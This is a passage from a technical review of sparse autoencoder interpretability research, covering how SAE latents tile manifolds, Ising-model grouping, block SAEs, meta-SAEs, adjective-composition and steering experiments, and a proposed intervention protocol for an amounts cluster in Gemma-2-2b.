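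They describe three ways for latents to represent a manifold. In *capture*, the same small group of latents is active at every point on the manifold, and the strengths of their activations determine the position. A circle lies in a plane, so two latents are enough if activations can be negative. Ordinary SAE latents can't have negative activations, so a circle centred on zero needs at least three latents.

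In *shattering*, each latent is active on its own stretch of the manifold and inactive elsewhere. In *dilution*, several highly redundant latents are active at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call both *tiling*. All three can reconstruct the activations accurately, as *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out, so a good reconstruction score can't distinguish them.

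Capture gives a complete co-occurrence graph, while shattering gives a graph with no links, so a method based on joint firing can't find shattering. The seven weekday latents look like a shattered circle, and only the hub connects them. Dilution links latents for neighbouring values. Suppose ten latents are evenly spaced around a circle and each covers 20% of it. Each latent then overlaps either neighbour on 10% of the circle, compared with the 4% expected by chance, and never overlaps the latent opposite.

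The four position latents in the web-address cluster, which are active in different parts of the string, could be a short version of such a chain. So could the latents for "some of" and "all of", with "most of" between them. This second example also shows how a manifold differs from ambiguity, although in both cases one latent's activation rises as another's falls. "Most" is a definite amount, so a model given "most of" need not be uncertain between "some" and "all". The distinction may not always be this clear, since Bhalla and colleagues cite work in which distances on a manifold reflect uncertainty between its values.

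One experiment tested these ideas with known answers, using 48 constructed manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. Each input contained four of them. The TopK SAEs trained on these inputs had 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 could be active at once. As the number of active latents rose, the SAEs went from shattering to capture, and then to dilution.

Capture scores were highest with about four active latents, which is surprisingly few. The manifolds occupy one to four dimensions each, about 2.6 on average, so capturing four of them should take around ten active latents. With only four, each manifold gets one on average, and one latent can't trace a circle. The best score probably reflects partial success rather than capture as Bhalla and colleagues define it.

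Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For known manifolds such as colours, temperatures and years, they picked the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well these reconstructed the manifold. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so the latents representing it did not form a compact group. They conclude that real SAEs are in the dilution regime.

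Decoder directions also matched poorly between SAEs, but the SAEs' activations on a given manifold agreed well. If individual latents vary this much between SAEs, any one of them may not be a part that the model uses.

The years manifold shows that tiling and composition can overlap. Most of the SAEs had latents for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. In the ideal case, ten digit latents and twenty decade latents would cover 200 years, which is a compositional code. Each digit latent would have a Jaccard similarity of only 1/29, or about 0.03, with each decade latent, so a threshold like the one for the weekday cluster would split the group.

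This composition of decade and final digit may come partly from Llama's tokenizer. It cuts long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7". Bhalla and colleagues recorded activations on the last token, so a latent for years ending in 7 might just be a latent for the token "7". The decade would then have to come from the context. The activations would still combine two pieces of information, but the tokenizer would have separated them.

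### Finding direct links with an Ising model

Bhalla and colleagues point out that raw co-occurrence mixes two kinds of dependence. Latents may fire together because they represent the same manifold, or because separate concepts tend to appear in the same text. To separate these, they fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of active latents the probability

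$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how much latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together when all the other latents are held fixed, and it is negative if they tend not to. If every firing pattern has some chance of occurring, $J_{ij}$ is zero exactly when the two latents are independent given all the others. For example, suppose "plaintiff" and "statute" latents fire together only because both words occur in legal text. If the SAE also has a latent for legal text, that latent accounts for the co-occurrence, and the coupling between "plaintiff" and "statute" is zero.

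The signs of the couplings also help identify the regime. Capture should give positive couplings, shattering negative ones, and dilution a mixture. Bhalla and colleagues group latents by the size of their couplings, regardless of sign, so mutually exclusive latents can form a group. Their method could in principle find the seven weekdays without a hub.

For the coloured shapes, this correction depends on whether the SAE has a latent that fires on every coloured shape. If it does, then once this latent is known to be active, learning that the shape is red does not change the probability that it is a circle, so "red" and "circle" have no direct coupling. The colours still exclude each other, and so do the shapes. The method would therefore find a group of colours and a group of shapes, which is closer to the parts than a single cluster of all eight.

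If the SAE has no latent for coloured shapes in general, however, the coupling between "red" and "circle" is strongly positive, because when all the other colours and shapes are off, the two are either both on or both off. Bhalla and colleagues mention topic as a hidden cause of correlation, but an Ising model can only remove the effect of a topic if other latents represent it. Otherwise, latents that share a topic still appear to be directly linked.

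In the synthetic test, the couplings separated the manifolds well. The groups were clearest with about 8 to 16 active latents, the range in which counting dimensions predicts capture. The evidence from Llama is more limited. Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on nine latents, the three best for each of colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings and a simple conditional co-activation rate separated the three groups best. Cosine similarity between decoder directions and correlation between activation strengths both failed to separate them.

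This comparison can't show that the Ising model removes the effect of topic. Colours, weekdays and temperature are different topics, so a measure that responded only to topic would also separate them. A harder test would use two manifolds from the same kind of text, such as the temperature and the humidity in weather reports. The simpler measure also did about as well, so the Ising model's advantage on real latents is still unproven.

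The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels when applied to a whole SAE with 32,768 latents. It also found a new group that tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific writing. Bhalla and colleagues still call such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the couplings less clear.

### Why training breaks up multidimensional features

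Bhalla and colleagues proved that an ideal sparse method would capture a manifold if a compact group of directions spanned it and the dictionary's directions overlapped little enough. They left open why trained SAEs don't. In June 2026, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi) offered a proof that the L1 penalty is responsible.

They begin with a geometric bound. Suppose a feature can point in any direction within $d$ dimensions and has length $t$, and the SAE may use at most $k$ latents for it at a time, with $k$ less than $d$. To keep every error below $\varepsilon$, the number of latents $N$ must satisfy

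$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $t$ or $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one latent active at a time, halving the error doubles the number. If the error may be at most 10% of the length, each latent covers about 11.5 degrees, and an SAE with non-negative activations needs 32 of them. For a sphere, halving the error quadruples the number. If $k$ is at least $d$, however, $d$ directions are enough and the error is zero (again allowing negative activations).

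The bound leaves open whether an SAE would use one latent at a time. Dalili and Mahdavi show that the L1 penalty favors this, for the same reason that it favored diagonal latents in the two-by-two toy experiment. They start from an SAE with the correct perpendicular directions and a spare latent, and prove that turning the spare latent towards a diagonal eventually lowers the loss. By repeating the argument, they conclude that the best SAE has on the order of $(t/\lambda)^{d-1}$ latents for the feature.

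The proof is convincing about where the loss is lowest, but less convincing about what happens during training. The spare latent is inactive as it turns through the first part of its path, so the loss stays constant and provides no gradient to move the latent along. The proof therefore doesn't establish Dalili and Mahdavi's claim that the objective "actively" drives SAEs towards fragmentation. The proof also allows negative activations, which ReLU SAEs don't have.

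The result fits dilution poorly, although they present it as an explanation. An SAE with one active latent for each stretch of the feature is shattered, whereas Bhalla and colleagues found several redundant latents active at each point. Only one of the five types of SAE that they trained on Llama has an L1 penalty, so dilution in the others must have another cause. Perhaps a TopK SAE uses spare active latents on a feature that needs fewer.

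The proof also assumes that the feature is equally likely to point in any direction, so its space has no special axes. Two parts with independent strengths also fill a plane, but that plane has special axes, which can be found from the data. A fragmented group of latents could come from either kind of plane. To tell which, a researcher can look for a pair of axes along which the coordinates vary independently. A circle has no such pair, because each coordinate limits the other.

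To address this, Dalili and Mahdavi use an SAE whose units are blocks of several directions. It keeps the blocks that respond most strongly and has no sparsity penalty within a block. A separate penalty discourages blocks from using more dimensions than they need. They show that with this design, for a single feature of the kind in their proof, the loss is lowest when one block represents the whole feature.

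One test measures absorption, where a latent for a first letter fails to fire on some words that start with that letter. Absorption in GPT-2 Small fell from 37.2% with a standard SAE to 6.6% with a block SAE, and in Mistral-7B it fell from 24.0% to 18.3%. The blocks may not explain all of the difference, because the standard SAEs had about twice as much training data, and the one for Mistral had an L0 of 285, compared with 80 for the block SAE. In a fairer comparison on GPT-2 Small, which used the same data for every type of SAE, the block SAE had an absorption score of 0.046, compared with 0.114 for TopK, the best ordinary type.

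Similar methods have appeared for vision models. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced block-sparse featurizers, and *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains that they allow a whole circle of colours to switch on as one unit, which should in theory reduce tiling. Blocks would also make co-occurrence easier to interpret. Directions in the same block switch on together by design, so a study of composition could ignore co-occurrence within a block and count only how often different blocks are active together.

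### Parts in the model or parts in the SAE

None of these tests addresses whether an SAE's parts are a product of its size. Clusters shrink and become rarer as SAEs get wider, which could mean that the composition comes from the SAE rather than the model it was trained on, but doesn't establish it.

Clusters should fade with width even if the model does use the parts, so that conclusion doesn't follow. The sparsity penalty favours one active latent over two, so a wide SAE should tend to merge "red" and "circle" whether or not the model represents them separately. If the model uses a local code, a wide SAE should also learn the combinations, because they are the real features. Both accounts predict clusters in narrow SAEs and fewer in wide ones, so the trend doesn't distinguish between them. It shows only that a cluster in a narrow SAE is weak evidence of parts in the model.

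The decoder directions of wide SAEs are more informative. If activations are sums of parts, the direction for "red circle" should contain the directions for "red" and "circle", even when the SAE no longer has separate latents for those parts that could fire together. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) looked for this structure in SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the same layer where Clarke and colleagues measured the effect of width.

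They first moved latents from wider SAEs into narrower ones, a method they call stitching. Some of these latents had no close match in the narrower SAE, and adding them usually improved the reconstruction. For example, 657 of the latents in an SAE with 1,536 had no close match in an SAE with 768, including one for "make sure". The wider SAEs' other latents overlapped with ones the narrower SAE already had, and swapping them in for their counterparts reduced the average number of active latents. So wider SAEs represent some of the same information with fewer active latents, as Clarke and colleagues' capacity explanation requires. Some of the swapped-in latents each closely resembled several latents in the narrower SAE, as a composed latent would.

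Leask and colleagues then trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. They reconstructed each of a wide SAE's 49,152 directions from about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions of the wide SAE's latents. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions in 768 dimensions would explain only about 5% of a random direction, so the latents share components. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

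The narrow SAE has "scientist" and "German" latents that can fire together, and the wide SAE has an "Einstein" latent whose direction contains something similar. This is the best evidence here that composition doesn't vanish in wide SAEs. Counting joint firing would find a cluster only in the narrow SAE, although both SAEs describe the same activations. With "molecules", Peng and colleagues apply the same idea in the other direction, describing a narrow SAE's latents as mixtures of a wide SAE's latents.

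But a meta-SAE can fail to separate composition from topic and absorption, just as co-occurrence does, because a shared component need not be part of the meaning. The latent for rugby broke down into sports, words starting with R and references to Ireland, and the latent for the Android operating system included Californian cities. Ireland often comes up in connection with rugby, but it is not part of rugby in the way that red is part of a red circle. Meta-latents for first letters, such as the one for R, look like the result of absorption.

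Leask and colleagues' test of the labels doesn't separate these either. They gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the meta-latents active for a latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The four wrong options came from random latents, so knowing the general topic would often have been enough. Wrong options that shared all but one component with the right answer, such as a German composer or an English physicist when the answer was Einstein, would have tested whether the components specify the combination.

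The missing 45% of the variance matters for the same reason. It may be noise from a small meta-SAE, or it may contain information specific to Einstein beyond his being a famous German scientist. If each combination had a large component of its own, the model could be using a local code whose entries merely resemble each other. Even an exact sum would describe only the activations, and GPT-2 Small's later layers might still respond to "Einstein" as a whole without using the "German" part separately.

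## Testing composition on new phrases and by intervention

If GPT-2 Small uses "German" as one part of "Einstein", removing that part should change the model's predictions about Einstein's nationality but not its predictions about physics. The "German" latent should also fire on German names that weren't used to label it. Co-occurrence counts can't test either prediction, because they record which latents fire on a sample of text, not how the model uses them. Several studies have tested one prediction or the other, but none used the clusters that Clarke and colleagues found.

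### Adding adjectives to a noun

Bolik and colleagues, whose toy SAEs mostly did well on the union test, ran a related test on language models. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if latents stand for parts, those that fire on "shovel" should keep firing when "yellow" comes before it. The team took 200 nouns with five compatible adjectives each, such as colours, sizes and conditions, and put the phrases into the sentence "This is a …". They then compared the signature on the bare noun, $S_0$, with the signature on the same noun after $k$ adjectives, $S_k$. The lost-latent rate is

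$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}$$

If "shovel" activates 50 latents and 15 of them are silent on "shovel" in "yellow shovel", the rate is 30%.

The rates were typically between 20% and 60% across five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. With one adjective, the rate rose through the layers and levelled off at around 50%. With five adjectives, it was roughly 20 percentage points higher, but the first adjective usually caused the largest loss.

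The GPT-2 Small result is weak evidence about composition because its SAEs were TopK, and a TopK SAE, which activates a fixed number of latents on each token, can't pass this test. If it allows 32 active latents and "yellow" needs four of them, four of the latents that fired on "shovel" must switch off. That is a 12.5% loss even if the SAE has a perfect latent for every part. The SAEs for Gemma and Mistral can activate more latents on some tokens than on others, and they lost latents too, so a fixed count doesn't explain the loss in every model.

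The lost-latent rate also covers only half of the union test. It measures how many of the noun's latents disappear, but not whether any latents for "yellow" appear on the noun. An SAE would get a perfect score even if the adjective had no effect on the noun's latents.

The test also depends on word order. These models process text from left to right, so their activations on "shovel" are identical in "This is a shovel" and "This is a shovel that is yellow". The loss would therefore be exactly zero, even though the second sentence describes a yellow shovel just as "This is a yellow shovel" does. The test measures how an earlier adjective changes the activations on the noun, which is only one place where a model could combine the two.

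### What happened to the lost latents

Bolik and colleagues next checked whether the lost latents had been active earlier in the network. They took the SAE for the layer where the loss occurred and ran it on the activations of all earlier layers. In the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had fired earlier, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower for latents lost in the early and late layers. In Llama, the share was about 40% throughout, and in Mistral, where SAEs exist for only a few layers, it was about 80%.

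They take this to mean that the model still uses many of the lost latents, and that an SAE at a single layer misses this. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because a latent can fire in layer 5 without any later layer using it, and an SAE's latents may fire for unrelated reasons on layers it wasn't trained on. Running the same check on randomly chosen latents would show how much of the 60% is meaningful.

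They also looked at each lost latent's pre-activation, its value before the nonlinearity. A strongly negative value would suggest that the adjective had pushed the noun's activation vector away from the latent's direction, while a value near zero would mean that the vector no longer pointed in that direction. "Near zero" meant within one threshold of zero for JumpReLU SAEs and within 0.1 for the others.

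In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the lost latents that had fired earlier were near zero on the noun. Llama was similar, GPT-2 Small showed no clear pattern, and in Mistral almost all the values were negative. The cutoff of 0.1 may explain part of Mistral's result, because pre-activations grow with the length of the activation vector, which varies between models, and the cutoff is not adjusted for this.

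A near-zero value can also mean that the latent was barely active on the bare noun. A latent that drops from just above its threshold to just below it counts as lost, and so does one that drops from twenty times its threshold to zero. Weighting each latent by its activation on the bare noun would separate these cases.

### Failed composition or a changed context

One possible cause of the loss is interference. Latents' directions overlap, so adding new directions can push an old latent below its threshold. To simulate this, Bolik and colleagues added up to 2,000 random decoder directions to the noun's activations, scaled to the same length as the original vector. In some early and middle layers of the Gemma models, this switched off about as many latents as real adjectives did. But the loss from real adjectives increased with depth, and the simulated loss did not follow that pattern, so interference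 probably explains only some of the loss.

Absorption is another possible explanation, since a latent for "yellow shovel" could keep the one for "shovel" from activating. Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main one, because the Gemma SAEs, whose Matryoshka training reduces absorption, showed much the same trends as the others. This is weak evidence, because the Gemma SAEs differed from the others in both SAE type and language model.

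The loss of a latent when an adjective is added may also be correct. A model's activations on a noun contain information about the surrounding words and what is likely to come next, as well as the noun's meaning. A latent for "noun directly after an article" should stop firing when an adjective comes between them. This would fit the large effect of the first adjective, which changes the word before "shovel" from an article to an adjective, whereas a second one only replaces one adjective with another. Some adjectives also change what is true of the object. A broken shovel is less likely to be used for digging, so a latent that helps to predict digging might reasonably stop firing.

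The experiment needs a control in which the context changes but the description doesn't, such as "That was a shovel". If this change also switched off 30% of the latents, the adjectives would explain little of their loss. Bolik and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for paraphrases.

Knowing whether the same latents disappear each time is more useful than knowing how many do. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for latents whose activity changes in the same direction across several variants of a prompt. In 27 SAEs from eight language models, the changes found on one set of variants persisted on a separate set. Adjectives might behave similarly. If "yellow" switched off the same latents on "shovel", "car" and "door", a researcher could learn this rule and predict the signature of "yellow bicycle". The simple union of the two words' latents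 would be wrong, but the code would still be compositional in a looser sense. If each noun lost different latents, a researcher could not predict the phrase's signature from its words alone.

### Testing groups of latents on unseen text

Clarke and colleagues interpreted their clusters by examining plots of examples. A stricter approach is to choose a group of latents on one set of text and test it on another. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) did this for nouns, verbs and 15 other word classes in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, using an SAE with 131,072 latents on layer 30 of Llama-3-8B.

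For each word class, the researchers trained a classifier on the latents and ranked the latents by their weight in it. They then kept just enough of the top-ranked latents that at least one fired on 95% of the class's tokens. The groups contained 498 latents in total. A classifier using only these had an accuracy of about 0.88, the same as one using all the latents. When they replaced half of the 498 with random latents, accuracy fell to 0.69.

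On held-out text, most groups again fired on at least 95% of the tokens in their class. This is a lenient test, because a group counts as active if any of its latents fires, so adding a latent can never lower the score. The groups often fired on other classes too. Bondielli and colleagues measure this selectivity by dividing the rate at which the correct group fires by the sum of the rates for all the groups. A perfectly selective group would score 1 and chance would give 0.06. The average was 0.27. If the correct group fires 95% of the time, that score means about three and a half groups fire on each token on average. In simple sentences such as "I see the dog", only 19% of the groups that fired were correct.

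Bondielli and colleagues also added adjectives to some of these sentences. Changing "There is a dog" to "There is a loyal dog" activated more adjective latents, an effect they describe as additive. This doesn't conflict with the adjective test, because they counted latents across the whole sentence, and the added token "loyal" would activate its own latents under a local code as well.

Their controls are relevant to any cluster that seems to have a clear subject. A classifier using the model's token embeddings, which contain no context, was as accurate as the one using SAE latents. When the researchers gave each word a random label, a classifier still learned those labels with an accuracy of 0.54. A group of latents can therefore score well partly by recognising particular words, so a convincing test should hold out whole words or phrases, not just sentences.

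### When the effects of latents add up

Interventions can show whether a model uses its latents as separate units. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active latents on one token of a prompt and removed different subsets of them. They left everything else in the activation vector unchanged, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. They then let the model continue and measured its response as a single number.

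Their *SAE additivity residual*, or SAR, measures how badly the latents' separate effects predict their joint effect. Suppose there are two latents, A and B. The response is 0 with neither, 1 with only A and 2 with only B. If the effects add up, it should be 3 with both, but suppose it is 5. The additive model that fits best predicts −0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5, so it is wrong by 0.5 each time and its mean squared error is 0.25. The variance of the four responses is 3.5. The residual is the first number divided by the second:

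$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{0.25}{3.5} \approx 0.07$$

The subscript 1 means that the additive model includes only the effects of single latents. Sixteen latents have 65,536 subsets, so Ma and colleagues sampled 384 per prompt, fitted the additive model to 256 of them and tested it on the other 128.

An interaction can be strong even when the residual is low. Suppose the response is 1 when both latents are present and 0 otherwise. Neither latent has any effect without the other, yet $\text{SAR}_1$ is only 1/3, because an additive model explains two thirds of the variance.

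The residual is more informative when compared with the residual for other coordinates. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 latents' contributions with 16 mixtures of them that covered the same space and had the same sum. They tested six behaviours, including subject–verb agreement and recalling facts, in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The latents had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the mixtures.

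The latents predict these responses better than random mixtures of the same latents do. Random mixtures are a fairly weak baseline, since each one usually contains a little of every latent. A more direct test of composition would compare an SAE that has "red" and "circle" latents with one that has a "red circle" latent.

Ma and colleagues also fitted models with a term for every pair of latents. Rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of held-out subsets, rose from 0.978 to 0.996 on average. It improved in all 18 combinations, and by more than it did with the same number of random three-latent terms. The effects of these latents are therefore mostly additive, with small but real interactions between pairs.

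Additive effects are much weaker evidence about parts of meaning. Ma and colleagues prove that the residual is zero for any coordinates, even random mixtures with no meaning, if the response is a linear function of the activations plus a constant. Part of the additivity may therefore come from the simplicity of the later layers. In eight of nine comparisons, the residual was lower in late layers than in early ones, and the random mixtures showed the same decrease equally often. Two unrelated latents, such as one for French and one for plurals, could also have perfectly additive effects without combining into anything.

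Additive effects can produce a new meaning. Suppose the "some of" latent adds 2 to the model's score for the answer "some" and 1.5 to its score for "most", while the "all of" latent adds 2 to "all" and 1.5 to "most". Each latent alone favours its own answer, but together they give "most" a total of 3 and the other two answers 2 each. The model then chooses an answer that neither latent produces by itself, even though measuring the scores would show no interaction.

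### Steering several concepts at once

Removing latents tests whether a model depends on them. Steering raises a latent's activation to test whether the model's output changes as the label predicts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and scientific. They studied SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small language model, and Gemma-2-2b.

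Most latents tracked only one property, but each property was spread over many latents. Adding more latents to a classifier stopped helping much only after it had at least ten. By the usual correlational measures, the SAEs had separated the properties well.

However, steering toward one value of a property, such as positive sentiment, changed unrelated properties as well as making that value more likely. For each value, Mueller and colleagues chose the latent with the largest estimated effect and set it to five times its maximum activation. They then used linear probes to read all four properties from the model's final layer.

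They measured this with a selectivity score, the size of the intended effect divided by the total size of the effects on other properties. The score averaged about 0.25 for ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2b. For a latent with that score, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. The total covers at most nine other values, so the average side effect is at least 44% as large as the intended one.

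However, when the researchers steered with two latents together, the joint effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, which explained between 93% and 100% of the variance. A latent labelled "positive sentiment" can therefore have additive effects and still change the tense, which a clean sentiment part should not do.

Ma and colleagues found much less additivity when they steered Llama-3.1 8B with combinations of 16 published latents. They measured the model's overall response to 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. The latents' separate effects left about 64% of the variation unexplained, and rank fidelity was only 0.59. Including the effects of pairs raised rank fidelity to 0.78. The gap between the two studies could come from the number of latents or from what they measured. A linear probe on the final layer probably responds more linearly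 than a model's performance on exam questions does.

Deng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a model combines parts. They swapped groups of latents in Gemma-2-2b to change the country an answer was about, the relation (such as "capital" or "language"), or both at once. The model answered "English" when they asked for the capital of China but switched off the groups for "China" and "capital" and amplified those for "Nigeria" and "language".

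| Task | Concept swapped | Relation swapped | Both swapped | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% | 89% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% | 74% |
| Verb forms | 48% | 23% | 19% | 11% |

The last column multiplies the two single success rates. For country facts, the double swap worked about as often as expected if the two swaps didn't interfere. Translation fell somewhat short of this. The verb groups worked poorly even on their own. In one failure, the researchers tried to change the question from an antonym of "break" to the capitalised form of "include", and the model answered "Exclude", which keeps the old antonym relation and adds the new capitalisation.

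Deng and colleagues found the groups with one style of prompt, and the swaps still worked when tested with another. The groups also worked better than single latents. The double swap for country facts succeeded 90% of the time with groups, but 75% with only the most influential latent for each concept and relation. Like Mueller and colleagues' results, this suggests that one part can require several latents. However, the researchers selected the groups by hand, partly by whether they changed the answers sensibly. The groups also link latents across layers, unlike Clarke and colleagues' clusters.

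Clarke and colleagues cite a small 2024 course project in which Parsons tried to steer related latents together. Parsons studied layer 7 of GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts about which sport an athlete plays, and grouped latents into clusters if their contributions to the correct answer rose and fell together. Parsons expected that suppressing several latents from one cluster would do more damage than suppressing the same number from different clusters, but found no visible difference with sets of up to four latents. This result doesn't count against composition, because it is what should happen if the latents' effects simply add up and those in different clusters matter about equally.

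### A protocol for the amounts cluster

The cluster of amounts in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b is a good candidate for a full test because its labels lead to specific predictions. It has a hub and latents for "one of n", "some of" and "all of", and Clarke and colleagues found that the balance between "some of" and "all of" varies with the size of the amount.

The first step is to collect phrases that weren't used to label the latents, such as "half of", "a third of", "several of" and "the bulk of". Each should appear in many different sentences. People who haven't seen the activations would estimate the percentage that each phrase expresses. The test should hold out whole phrases, since a classifier that has seen "half of" in one sentence can recognise it in another. It also needs phrases such as "the colour of", on which none of the four latents should activate. Any total must come before "of",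 because Gemma can't use later words.

Next, a researcher would fit models that predict the estimated percentage from the activations on "of", and compare them on the held-out phrases:

- the best single latent in the whole SAE, using its strength
- the on/off states of the cluster's four latents
- the strengths of the "some of" and "all of" latents
- the strengths of all four latents
- the model's full activation vector

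The results support composition only if the two strengths together outperform the best single latent. The full vector shows how much information is available. With only 30 phrases, the sample size is 30 regardless of the number of sentences, so the researcher should calculate uncertainty by phrase.

Even clearly better predictions would not show that Gemma uses these latents. A linear model would predict equally well from two independent mixtures of the "some of" and "all of" strengths, so identifying the latents as the parts of the composition requires an intervention rather than decoding.

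The intervention needs an output that depends on the amount, such as the answer to "There were ten students. Some of them passed. How many passed?" But the word "some" stays in the prompt, and Gemma can get the amount from there instead of from "of". So the researcher should first copy the whole activation vector on "of" from a sentence with "all of" into the matching sentence with "some of". If the answer doesn't change, the researcher can't use this output to test the cluster and needs another, such as the model's prediction for the word right after "of". If the answer does change, the researcher can judge the latents against the size of that change.

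With four latents there are only 16 subsets, so the researcher can try every one and calculate the additivity residual exactly. As in Ma and colleagues' experiment, the rest of the activation vector should stay fixed. The labels make these predictions:

| Change to the latents on "of" | Prediction |
|---|---|
| In "most of", remove "all of" | The amount falls towards "some" |
| In "most of", remove "some of" | The amount rises towards "all" |
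| In "most of", remove both | The amount falls to "one", which the hub signals when it fires alone |
| In any phrase, remove the hub | The model becomes less certain that the phrase expresses an amount at all |
| In "some of", gradually raise "all of" | The amount passes through "many", "most" and "almost all" |

Two controls would make the results easier to trust. Changing unrelated latents of similar strength should have little effect on the amount, and changing the cluster's latents should have little effect on properties such as tense or topic. Mueller and colleagues' results suggest that the second control will be harder to pass.

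All these predictions could hold even if "some" and "all" are two ends of one scale. To test this, the researcher can multiply both latents' strengths by the same factor, which keeps their ratio fixed. On a scale, only the ratio should affect the amount. If the latents are separate parts, like "red" and "circle", each strength should carry its own information.

The last row of the table gives the clearest way to refute composition. Suppose copying the whole vector from different sentences changes the amount smoothly from "some" through "most" to "all", but raising the "all of" latent leaves the answer at "some" until it jumps to "all". Then Gemma does not build "most" from these two latents, even if they reliably fire together on it.
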